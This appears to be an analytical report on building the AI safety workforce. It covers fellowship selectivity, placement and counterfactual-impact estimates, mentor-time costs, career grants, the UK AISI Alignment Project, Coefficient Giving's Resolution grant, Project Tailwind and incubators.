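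Many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, accepts about 3 percent and says that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 percent. Applicants can improve their odds by applying to several. Someone with a 3 percent chance at each of five programmes has a 14 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. But the programmes probably want many of the same people, which helps the strongest applicants and hurts the rest.

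Applying also takes a lot of time. One applicant logged 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors, and didn't get an offer (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). If all 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 spent four hours on the first stage, and the 600 who went furthest spent another 18, the total would be 19,600 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. The 12 weeks of research done by 120 fellows add up to roughly 31 years.

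Some programmes nevertheless admitted fewer people than they had room for in 2026. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs short training courses, told Thomas-Walters that it admits only applicants who meet a fixed standard. If 15 out of 100 applicants meet it, the course runs with 15 people, though it would have taken 25 if that many had qualified. A funder's standard for grants can leave money unspent in the same way.

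Such a standard is only as good as the organisers' ability to judge applicants. *MATS fellow selection* finds that applications explain at most about a quarter of the differences in the ratings mentors later gave fellows. Scores on a standard programming test helped people get in, but in three consecutive cohorts they had no relation to mentors' ratings.

Suppose that applications explain a quarter of the variation in how well people would do, and that MATS admits the top 5.5 percent. A typical person from the next 5.5 percent would then have about a 40 percent chance of doing better than a typical fellow. The real chance is probably lower. MATS only has marks for people it admitted, and because their applications were all strong, the link between applications and performance looks weaker than it is. But a programme that leaves ten places empty is almost certainly turning away some people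 who would have done as well as those it took.

A fellowship with money and spare rooms still can't grow if no mentor wants the next applicant. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that mentors, not fellows, are the programme's main clients. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose whom to work with, and the best of them want only the best applicants. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

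The 2026 waiting list of 63 people is evidence for his view. Mentors had ranked them, so somebody thought they were good enough, but there was no room. Another organiser with empty places and willing mentors could have invited them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template rejection letters that point applicants towards other opportunities, and programmes could go further by sharing waiting lists with each other, if applicants consent.

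### What the placement figures count

Berger's figure of over 80 percent of alumni in AI safety comes from MATS, but the MATS website gives 75 percent for people who took part before 2026. The difference could reflect the date, the definition of safety work, or recent alumni who were still looking for jobs. MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at either number.

The most detailed public study of fellowship outcomes is a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. The combined figure of 78 percent overstates how many had found an employer, because independent researchers usually live on short grants or savings.

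The people who didn't reply matter even more. If the 72 who replied were 46 percent of those surveyed, about 157 people received the survey, and 56 of them are known to have been in the field. If half of those who didn't reply were also in the field, the true share was 63 percent, and if none were, it was 36 percent. People who had left the field were probably less interested in replying.

A 2025 survey shows the same bias. Among the 123 alumni who chose to answer, between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort from the fourth onwards said they worked for an AI safety organisation. *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful people. MATS's figure for all alumni is lower, at 75 percent, which suggests that the warning is justified, although the definitions may differ.

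Clay searched LinkedIn by hand instead of surveying alumni, and collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and the governance fellowship GovAI. About 80 percent appeared to be working in AI safety. He produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work, and he calls it directional. He estimates that he found only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest didn't list the fellowship. A reader pointed out that he had 218 profiles for MATS, which claimed 446 alumni. Alumni who have gone back to ordinary software work have less reason to list a safety fellowship, so Clay's method probably misses the same people as a survey does.

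Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a London research programme, claimed 90 percent in its recruitment posts, and that Talos, a policy fellowship, claimed 70 percent (58 of 83 people) in a donation appeal. Only two of the 17 programmes she examined gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The available evidence suggests that well over half of the people who finish a selective fellowship work in AI safety some time later, but it doesn't support much more than that.

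### Who would have entered anyway

None of the 17 programmes has compared its fellows with similar applicants it rejected, although most hold application scores for both. MATS came closest to measuring its counterfactual effect, by asking alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent by one to six months. The 78 percent includes people who answered only "possibly", and the most common publication was a forum post.

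Thirty percent of the alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be attributing to the programme what is really the result of good selection. She may be right about some of them, but others might be willing to work unpaid for three months because they value the mentor and the contacts so highly. The alumni's answers are therefore better evidence about stipends than about the programme's effect.

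MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the program, and let them choose more than one answer. 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent mentioned working at a technology company that didn't work on alignment. So about a quarter of them might have done alignment research that winter even without MATS.

Even a fellow who would never have entered the field adds nothing to it if she takes a job that someone equally good would have filled. Thomas-Walters therefore asks both what the fellow would have done and whom the employer would have hired. Both answers affect what a funder pays for each researcher it adds:

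Cost per added researcher = cost per fellow / (share placed × share who would not otherwise have entered × share of jobs that nobody as good would have filled)

The table uses $60,000 per fellow and the 75 percent placement rate. It also uses the assumption from the earlier supervision example that each fellow takes five hours of a mentor's time per week, or 60 hours over 12 weeks.

| Would not otherwise have entered | Job would not have gone to someone as good | Cost per added researcher | Mentor hours per added researcher |
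|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $80,000 | 80 |
| 50% | 100% | $160,000 | 160 |
| 50% | 50% | $320,000 | 320 |
| 20% | 50% | $800,000 | 800 |

A funder with money to spare might accept any of these costs for someone who will do good research for ten years. The mentors' time is harder to justify. In the last row, each added researcher takes half a year of a senior researcher's time.

Kidd replies that MATS exists mainly to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who expects powerful AI soon. If a fellow who would have entered anyway starts a year earlier, the $80,000 in the first row buys an extra year of a junior researcher's work for less than a year's salary. But the survey suggests smaller gains, since only 24 percent of respondents reported that a publication came out sooner.

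A few fellows may also account for most of the benefit. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and one such organisation could be worth more than the rest of its cohort. The ML4Good commenter expects that the best three people in a class of 15 will often achieve more than the other 12. Thomas-Walters has argued that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help. She is probably right about getting a job, but starting an organisation depends more on meeting the right people at the right time, and Hobbhahn credits MATS with making that happen.

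Some of what alumni value helps them more than it helps the field. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV or a reference may just move one applicant ahead of another, but it can also give employers information they can't get from an interview. A fellowship is in effect a three-month trial paid for by the funder, so it may lead cautious employers to hire people they would otherwise have rejected.

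Kidd says Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail several times, but it has never published the results. He thinks Coefficient's staff are better placed to judge that impact than outside evaluators, who would need deep knowledge of safety research, though he admits a conflict of interest. Coefficient could settle some of these questions by releasing its analyses with personal details removed.

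### The money and the hours that fellowships use

Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on AI safety talent programmes so far. That must exclude much of the money raised, because Kairos, which supports student safety groups, has just raised $50 million and BlueDot has $35 million. Kairos raised its money partly on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

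Fellowships can't absorb much of a billion-dollar budget. At $60,000 per fellow, 360 MATS fellows a year would cost $21.6 million. If all of this year's roughly 2,250 fellows cost that much, the total would be $135 million, or 7.5 percent of the $1.8 billion that funders may give to AI safety in 2026. The real total is lower because many programmes pay no stipend. Fellowships could let funders spend far more afterwards, because each graduate who finds a job costs perhaps $200,000 a year to employ.

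Fellowships draw most heavily on mentors' time. At five hours a week each, 360 MATS fellows take up 21,600 hours a year, or 13.5 years of full-time senior work. If research managers took over three of the five hours, as in the earlier example, this would fall to 5.4 years. MATS also handles advertising, selection and logistics. *MATS Funding*, an older fundraising page on Manifund, presents this as a way to make mentoring easier.

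Giving each of the 2,250 fellows even two hours a week for 12 weeks would take 34 person-years of senior work. That would be at least a quarter of the working time of the 70 to 130 people in McAleese's technical organisations who might be able to train others. Volunteers are unlikely to give that much, so probably many fellows get less attention and many mentors come from elsewhere. MATS alone lists about 100 mentors, including staff of AI companies. Its alumni reported that their least helpful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience.

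A funder can't buy more of mentors' time directly while mentors are unpaid. It could pay mentors' employers for the hours, or pay for more research managers. More stipends for fellows will only increase the number of people waiting for the same mentors.

### Whether there are jobs at the end

Judging by counts of safety workers, organisations devoted to AI safety appear to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, a field of 1,400 people adds 280 to 420 jobs a year. If 75 to 80 percent of the 1,750 to 2,200 new fellows are to work in AI safety, they will need about 1,300 to 1,750 jobs, three to six times as many as the field adds.

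The comparison is rough. The count of 1,400 is probably too low, some employers replace people who leave, and AI companies have been growing much faster than nonprofits. In addition, many fellows are students who will return to their degrees. But unless hiring speeds up a lot, the placement rates of earlier, smaller cohorts won't hold for this one.

Some fellows already seem to be waiting for jobs. In MATS's 2024 survey, 39 percent of alumni wanted help finding one. Clay found that 11 percent of fellows went on to another fellowship, and that the figure was 20 percent for ERA, a programme in Cambridge. Kidd doesn't think this is bad, and compares it to students doing several internships before they graduate. Another reader wondered how many of them return mainly for the money. A fellow who does a second programme because she can't find a job uses another 60 hours of a mentor's time and takes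 a place from a newcomer.

Fellowships thus move part of the shortage from training to hiring. That is progress if the graduates can run projects with little supervision, which is what employers told Teichman they wanted. Twelve weeks may be enough training for someone with years of research experience. In the 2024 survey, 40 percent of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and 20 percent had a doctorate.

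### Experienced people, managers and generalists

Fellowships mostly select for research skills, so they do little to ease the shortage of managers, founders and operations staff. Some programmes have begun to change this. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and members of Coefficient's technical safety team mentor one group. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* asks for general skills that suit future grantmakers, such as clear communication, good judgement and a sense of ownership. Astra's strategy and governance stream looks for people who will start and own projects, and has more than 25 mentors from Coefficient Giving and other organisations.

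These programmes are harder to staff than research fellowships because the best mentors for future grantmakers and directors are already short of time. There seems to be no shortage of people who want such jobs. Kidd says that MATS hires about 2 percent of applicants for its operations jobs.

Thirteen mid-career professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*. A fellowship at $6,400 a month pays at a rate of about $77,000 a year, but it lasts three months, is usually in Berkeley or London, and doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. That may attract a recent graduate but probably not a manager with a mortgage. In late 2025 MATS said it wanted to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which would suit mid-career people much better.

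Doctoral students can also get longer funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 people chosen from 240 applications, 35 percent more than the year before. These students already have supervisors at their universities, so the fellowship adds research on a chosen subject without drawing on the mentors MATS depends on.

None of these programmes seems to train cohorts of research managers. But MATS's own managers get plenty of practice, since MATS says they help fellows from many research groups with everything from stalled projects to career advice. If safety organisations hired some of them, MATS would have to train replacements, but the field would gain people who can take work off senior researchers. That might raise absorptive capacity more than adding the same number of fellows would.

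### Grants for individual career changes

A funder can also pay people directly to study, do independent research or look for work. Coefficient does this through its career development and transition funding. Supporting one person for six months at MATS's stipend rate would cost $38,400 and use no mentor's time.

The grant also doesn't provide the mentorship and contact with other fellows that most fellows value. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of the other fellows. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 24 percent expected that without MATS they would have had a stipend but no mentor. One alumnus who had tried this wrote, "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me".

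Individual grants also take up grantmakers' time. A funder of MATS investigates one organisation and the mentors choose the fellows, but for career grants the funder's staff must judge every applicant. A grantmaker who had 31 weeks a year for grants and spent one week on each would give away about $1.2 million, while Muehlhauser expects a new hire to give away $30 million or more. Quick decisions, or regrantors who already know the applicants, would greatly reduce the time each grant takes.

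Nobody seems to have published evidence of how many people enter the field because of a career grant. Thomas-Walters quotes Coefficient's review of its call for proposals on careers work, which found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes. Thomas-Walters also says Coefficient is considering shared standards.

Without better evidence, career grants make most sense for people who need money more than supervision. An experienced engineer may need six months of funding to leave a job and learn the subject, and a fellow with a good record may need an income while a safety organisation takes eight months to decide whether to hire her. Supporting the fellow for those eight months at $6,400 a month would cost $51,200, less than the $60,000 for a second fellowship, and would take up no mentor's time.

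## Grants that come with compute, advice or help in founding an organisation

A career grant gives someone money but leaves them to find a mentor, compute and colleagues. Some funders also supply these, or help people start organisations that can. This raises absorptive capacity if grantees couldn't have bought the help themselves, but much of the help comes from senior researchers, whose time is already scarce.

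### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, and sometimes more. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes support designed around each successful applicant's project, which might combine cash, cloud computing credits and help from expert researchers. Companies could seek venture capital instead of a grant. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the cloud credits were worth £5 million at launch and came from Amazon's cloud business.

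Applicants began with a form whose main answers could run to 1,200 words, four times what Open Philanthropy had asked for earlier that year. More than 800 applications still arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and gave each team an adviser, called a research sponsor, who spent up to four weeks helping to improve the research plan and budget. A separate panel judged the final proposals so that sponsors couldn't favour teams they had helped. The 60 winning projects, about 7 percent of the applications, came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

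The average award is uncertain because UK AISI has described the same £27 million in two ways. In February 2026, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gave it as the total funding available, after new partners added £12 million. By August, the institute stated on its website that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

| Reading of the figures | Spent on 60 projects | Average award |
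|---|---|---|
| The first round awarded the whole £27M | £27M | £450,000 |
| The £27M includes £5M of cloud credits | £22M in cash | £367,000 |
| The first round spent only the launch fund | £15M | £250,000 |

The August statement is later and refers specifically to the first round, so £450,000 is the best estimate. If the last row were correct, £12 million would have been left for later projects.

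Some of the winners are senior academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study incentives and information, are working out how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and how a system's behaviour changes with what its designers let it remember or make it forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. These researchers already know how to direct research but may lack knowledge of alignment, which AISI can supply through an adviser far more quickly than anyone could train a new professor.

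In February UK AISI promised to open a second round that summer, and repeated the date in *Our priority research areas*. By August, *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" without giving a reason, although AISI expected to run other grant schemes for academics. A professor who had planned to apply in the summer and recruit a doctoral student in December would have had to find another funder.

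Every grantee must submit a final report, which AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. A two-year project that started in January 2026 will report around the end of 2027. The short projects that AISI itself pays for should finish sooner. AISI's guidance doesn't commit it to publishing the reports.

### What each part of the bundle relieves

| Part | Shortage it relieves | Whose time it uses | Main weakness |
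|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money for salaries and expenses | Grantmakers' | Ends with the project |
| Cloud credits | Compute | The grantee's engineers' | Of little use to theorists |
| Help with the proposal | Fundable proposals | Senior alignment researchers' | 41 of the 101 teams helped received no grant |
| Advice during the project | Supervision and knowledge of the field | Senior alignment researchers' | Depends on particular people staying |
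| Venture capital | Money for companies | Investors' and founders' | Investors expect a return |
| One application to many funders | Grantmakers | One team's, on behalf of the rest | All the funders depend on that team |

Cloud credits are the easiest part to supply. If AISI had divided the original £5 million equally, each of the 60 projects would have received £83,000, or about $112,000. At the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would keep five GPUs running for a year. At Amazon's prices it might well be only two or three, about as many as a typical academic already has. But economists and mathematicians may need very little computing, and if only a third of the projects used the credits, each could run about 15 GPUs at the $2.50 price. AISI can also arrange dedicated hardware for projects with special security needs. The main problem with credits is that they don't pay for an engineer,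 but AISI also gives its grantees cash.

The advice is much harder to buy elsewhere. AISI had previously used research sponsors in its smaller Challenge Fund, where they typically had only two weeks to help with a proposal. In the Alignment Project, sponsors also read the first-stage applications and usually hold monthly calls with the teams that win grants.

AISI hasn't published how many hours this takes. If sponsors spend 20 minutes on each of 800 applications, 12 hours on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and three hours a month for a year on each of the 60 projects, the total is roughly 270 + 1,210 + 2,160 = 3,640 hours, or 2.3 years of full-time work. That is £12 million (about $16 million) of grants per person-year, slightly below the range of $17 million to $33 million that Hazell's estimate implies for each full-time grantmaker. But the sponsors need to understand alignment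 research, and in the same hours they could have supervised 14 or 15 trainees for a year.

The time is probably well spent on some projects. In this example, monthly advice takes 36 hours a year per project. If an hour of a sponsor's time is worth five of a grantee's, the advice takes the equivalent of 180 grantee hours. A project with two full-time researchers has 3,200 hours of labour a year, so the advice needs to improve the project by only about 6 percent to be worthwhile. Advice could easily do that for an economist who is new to alignment. A team that has worked on alignment for years would gain less, so AISI should give most of its sponsors' time to newcomers.

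Grants that come with advice also depend on advisers who may leave. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. In June 2026 he and several members of AISI's alignment team started Resolution, which later received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving estimates that alignment had already gradually fallen to about 20 percent of his technical advising, with the rest spread across most of the institute's research teams. In August AISI was still offering grantees the support of its alignment team. Resolution's launch announcement doesn't mention the missing second round, so there is no evidence that the departures caused its absence.

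The small number of experts also creates conflicts of interest. UK AISI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as an adviser to the Alignment Project, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 awards. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers' published role is to guide research priorities, not to choose grants. Still, when a funder wants advice from leading alignment researchers, they or their colleagues will often want funding from it.

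Venture capital could fund a firm that sells safety tools, but few investors would back research that nobody will pay for. Under British subsidy rules, a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three years may be ineligible for another, a threshold well below the Project's £1 million limit. Investors can pay more because they receive a share of the company in return. AISI warned that projects with venture funding might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive results, which would reduce their value to other safety researchers.

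The single application process may save more labour than any other part of the bundle. The coalition includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Each partner can judge proposals by its own criteria, but the partners don't have to run separate calls, and applicants don't have to write a separate proposal for each one. A funder with few grantmakers could join such a coalition much sooner than it could hire its own team.

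### Testing bundles against cash

The Alignment Project's results won't show whether the bundle works better than cash. AISI's published rules don't provide for a comparison group. AISI also fits each package to the project, so the teams with the most compute or advice will differ from the others in many ways. If advised projects do better, the advice may have helped, or AISI may have given the best advisers to the most promising teams.

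To compare the bundle with cash fairly, a funder would choose at random which successful applicants receive the bundle and which receive cash of the same total value. That total has to include the sponsors' hours, or the bundle would seem cheaper than it is. Independent reviewers who didn't know which teams had received advice would judge the research. The funder would also record how soon each project produced results, how many compute credits went unused, and how many team members could later lead projects themselves. The last measure matters most for absorptive capacity, since a bundle could improve one paper without adding anyone who can direct the next.

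Sixty projects are too few for a trial to detect a modest improvement. Suppose half of the projects funded with cash alone succeed by some agreed standard. With 30 projects in each group, a trial would be likely to detect an improvement only if the bundle raised the success rate above 80 percent. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent would take nearly 400 projects in each group, as many as applied to the whole scheme. Several funders would have to run the same trial over several years.

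AISI could use its own records to learn sooner whether the sponsors' help improved proposals. The 41 shortlisted teams that didn't win received this help but no money. The teams that narrowly missed the shortlist received neither, and AISI gave them no individual feedback. If the 41 later won far more funding elsewhere than those teams, the help had probably improved their proposals. But the 41 were presumably somewhat stronger to begin with, so AISI would need to compare teams whose first applications had similar marks. This would test only the help with proposals, but it would cost little more than a survey.

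### How Coefficient creates grantees

Coefficient Giving uses active grantmaking to start some of the organisations it funds. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser lists gaps he wants new projects to fill, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors. After his staff have recruited a founder, they offer strategic advice, introductions and suggestions for important hires as well as money.

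The same method can expand the work of an existing organisation. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues worked closely with Heron AI Security to shortlist pressing problems in information security, and Heron then started programmes to address them.

The best-documented recent launch is Resolution, which Irving and his colleagues from AISI formed with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how AI models learn. They wanted to combine theory, experiments and a great deal of automated research in one large organisation, because existing groups were too small to do this and rarely shared ideas. At launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It received a $160 million grant, which became public in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

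Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a process that took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient promised $108 million and made the other $52 million depend on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. This is a sensible way to fund an organisation whose capacity nobody knows yet. If Resolution can't find enough good researchers, up to $52 million remains available for other work. Funders could use the same arrangement for smaller grants, which would let them approve an ambitious plan without first deciding whether the grantee can carry it out.

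The founders say Resolution was their own idea and grew out of their earlier work together. The case therefore shows how quickly Coefficient can support a launch, but not how well it finds gaps or recruits founders. An experienced team with a plan is also the easiest kind of new grantee to fund.

Resolution can absorb a lot of money with fairly few people. If the $108 million lasted three years and the staff averaged 40, Resolution would have $900,000 per person per year, more than four times the $200,000 used in earlier examples. The founders plan to spend heavily on compute and AI agents and pay well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer.

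The organisation will also compete for scarce people. Its founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the obstacles to spending money on alignment, and that they may make it worse. They don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. If 20 of Resolution's researchers had each been training one person a year elsewhere, the field would lose 20 training places a year. At the earlier cost of about $33,000 per place for a good research manager, replacing them would cost roughly $670,000 a year, a small sum beside a $160 million grant. But this works only if the remaining senior researchers have enough time to supervise the trainees alongside the managers. The founders have asked for ideas on posts for younger researchers with their own plans, and could fund some of these posts from their small regranting budget.

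### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a public search for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress and compares AI with industries that already have many independent safety bodies, such as aviation with its accident investigators and finance with its auditors. Coefficient wants similar institutions for AI and says that nobody is yet responsible for some basic problems.

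Tailwind goes further than a normal request for proposals because Coefficient looks for founders itself. It is using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and approaching more people directly. It is also arranging workshops and pitch days with other organisations. It wants "philanthropic founders", people with the drive to build an organisation that serves a need the market won't pay for. Its staff think many suitable people now work at the leading AI companies.

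The scouts and the bounty could save grantmakers a lot of time. Someone who has worked with an engineer for five years knows more about her than a grantmaker would learn in several interviews. But referrals tend to favour people who already have good connections, and the bounty gives scouts a reason to push hesitant friends into a hard job. Coefficient could weaken that incentive by paying part of the bounty only after the new organisation has run for a year. The Tailwind page doesn't give the size of the bounty or a budget for the programme.

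Other funders prefer to let founders bring them ideas. EA Funds, the home of the Long-Term Future Fund, argues for this approach in its new Transformative AI Fund. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects that it wouldn't have known to ask for, though it accepts that starting from a funder's list of needs works well for ideas that somebody has already noticed. It also points out that large grants to established organisations are possible only because somebody once made small ones. Tailwind partly meets the objection to funders' lists, since anyone can apply, but applicants may still take Coefficient's list of initiatives as a guide to what it will fund.

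Open calls and searches for founders find different projects. A funder is well placed to notice that no country can verify an AI treaty, because it talks to many groups working on the problem, but it is unlikely to invent a new research method. A field needs both kinds of project, and open calls for small sums are cheap enough to run alongside a search for founders, particularly if regrantors judge the applications.

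### Incubators

Specialist incubators do some of this work for people who are not yet ready for a large grant. Catalyze Impact helps would-be founders find partners and prepare to raise money. Halcyon Futures, which also backs the Alignment Project, gives new organisations early funding and help. Constellation looks for future founders through one stream of its Astra Fellowship. An incubator can support several inexperienced founders at once, and a funder can pay for all of them through one grant.

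An incubator can easily make its results look better than they are. Suppose one spends $2 million on 20 teams, ten of them start organisations, and seven of those are still running two years later. The incubator could report a 70 percent survival rate, although only 35 percent of its teams have a surviving organisation. Each survivor cost about $286,000. If three of the seven would have started without the incubator, it added four, at $500,000 each.

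Survival is also weaker evidence of success for a nonprofit than for a company, because a nonprofit can continue without customers for as long as a funder renews its grant. If the same funder pays for the incubator and for the organisations that come out of it, a high survival rate partly reflects that funder's own opinion. Better measures would be whether independent donors support an organisation and whether it has filled the gap its founders set out to fill. It would also help to know where its staff came from.

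### Whether founders are scarce

Many people in the field say that founders are hard to find, but they offer little evidence. Muehlhauser calls the supply of founders another bottleneck, Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution's founders describe a similar shortage. All of them have direct experience of the problem, but they also recruit founders or experienced staff themselves. None of them says how many people were approached, how many refused or how many projects still need a leader.

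Muehlhauser writes that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time looking. He says much of his team's success has come from finding people outside its immediate networks, who then built large new organisations with its support. If he is right, part of the shortage of founders comes from too little searching, and the supply depends on the number of grantmakers.

The search could still take a lot of work. Muehlhauser says the field needs dozens of new projects. If finding a founder and helping to launch each project took a grantmaker eight weeks, 36 projects would take 288 weeks. At 31 weeks a year per grantmaker, that would occupy more than nine people for a year, or between a sixth and a third of all the AI safety grantmakers in the world, by Hazell's estimate. If each project began with $2 million, the 36 would absorb $72 million, less than half of Resolution's grant. A funder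 that only wanted to spend its budget would ignore them. The case for creating new organisations is that they might do something nobody else is doing, and might be able to use much more money in a few years.

Pay also affects how many founders are available. Berger's point that safety staff at AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year applies to the people Tailwind hopes to attract. Someone who could earn $2 million and accepts $300,000 to run a nonprofit gives up $1.7 million every year. Paying the full $2 million would cost $6 million over three years, which is under 4 percent of a $160 million grant but would double the budget of an organisation that spends $2 million a year on everything else. Large organisations can therefore reduce the shortage somewhat by paying more, while small new ones depend on founders willing to take the pay cut. Anthropic's listing may help, because employees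 who can sell their shares will find it easier to accept a lower salary.

In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, Buhl, who has some experience of incubator work, thinks it is hard to find founders who are talented enough and aren't already doing something equally good or better. The person a funder most wants as a founder is often a senior researcher or manager whose current team depends on her, so moving her may help the new organisation but weaken the team she leaves.

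Suppose that a new organisation has ten people who together produce 12 units of useful work a year. If all ten came from other safety jobs where each produced one unit, the organisation adds only two units. If five of them came from outside the field, it adds seven, more than three times as much for the same budget and output. Funders therefore have a reason to favour founders who recruit from outside AI safety, and to pay new organisations to hire and train outsiders, even though experienced safety researchers would start work sooner.
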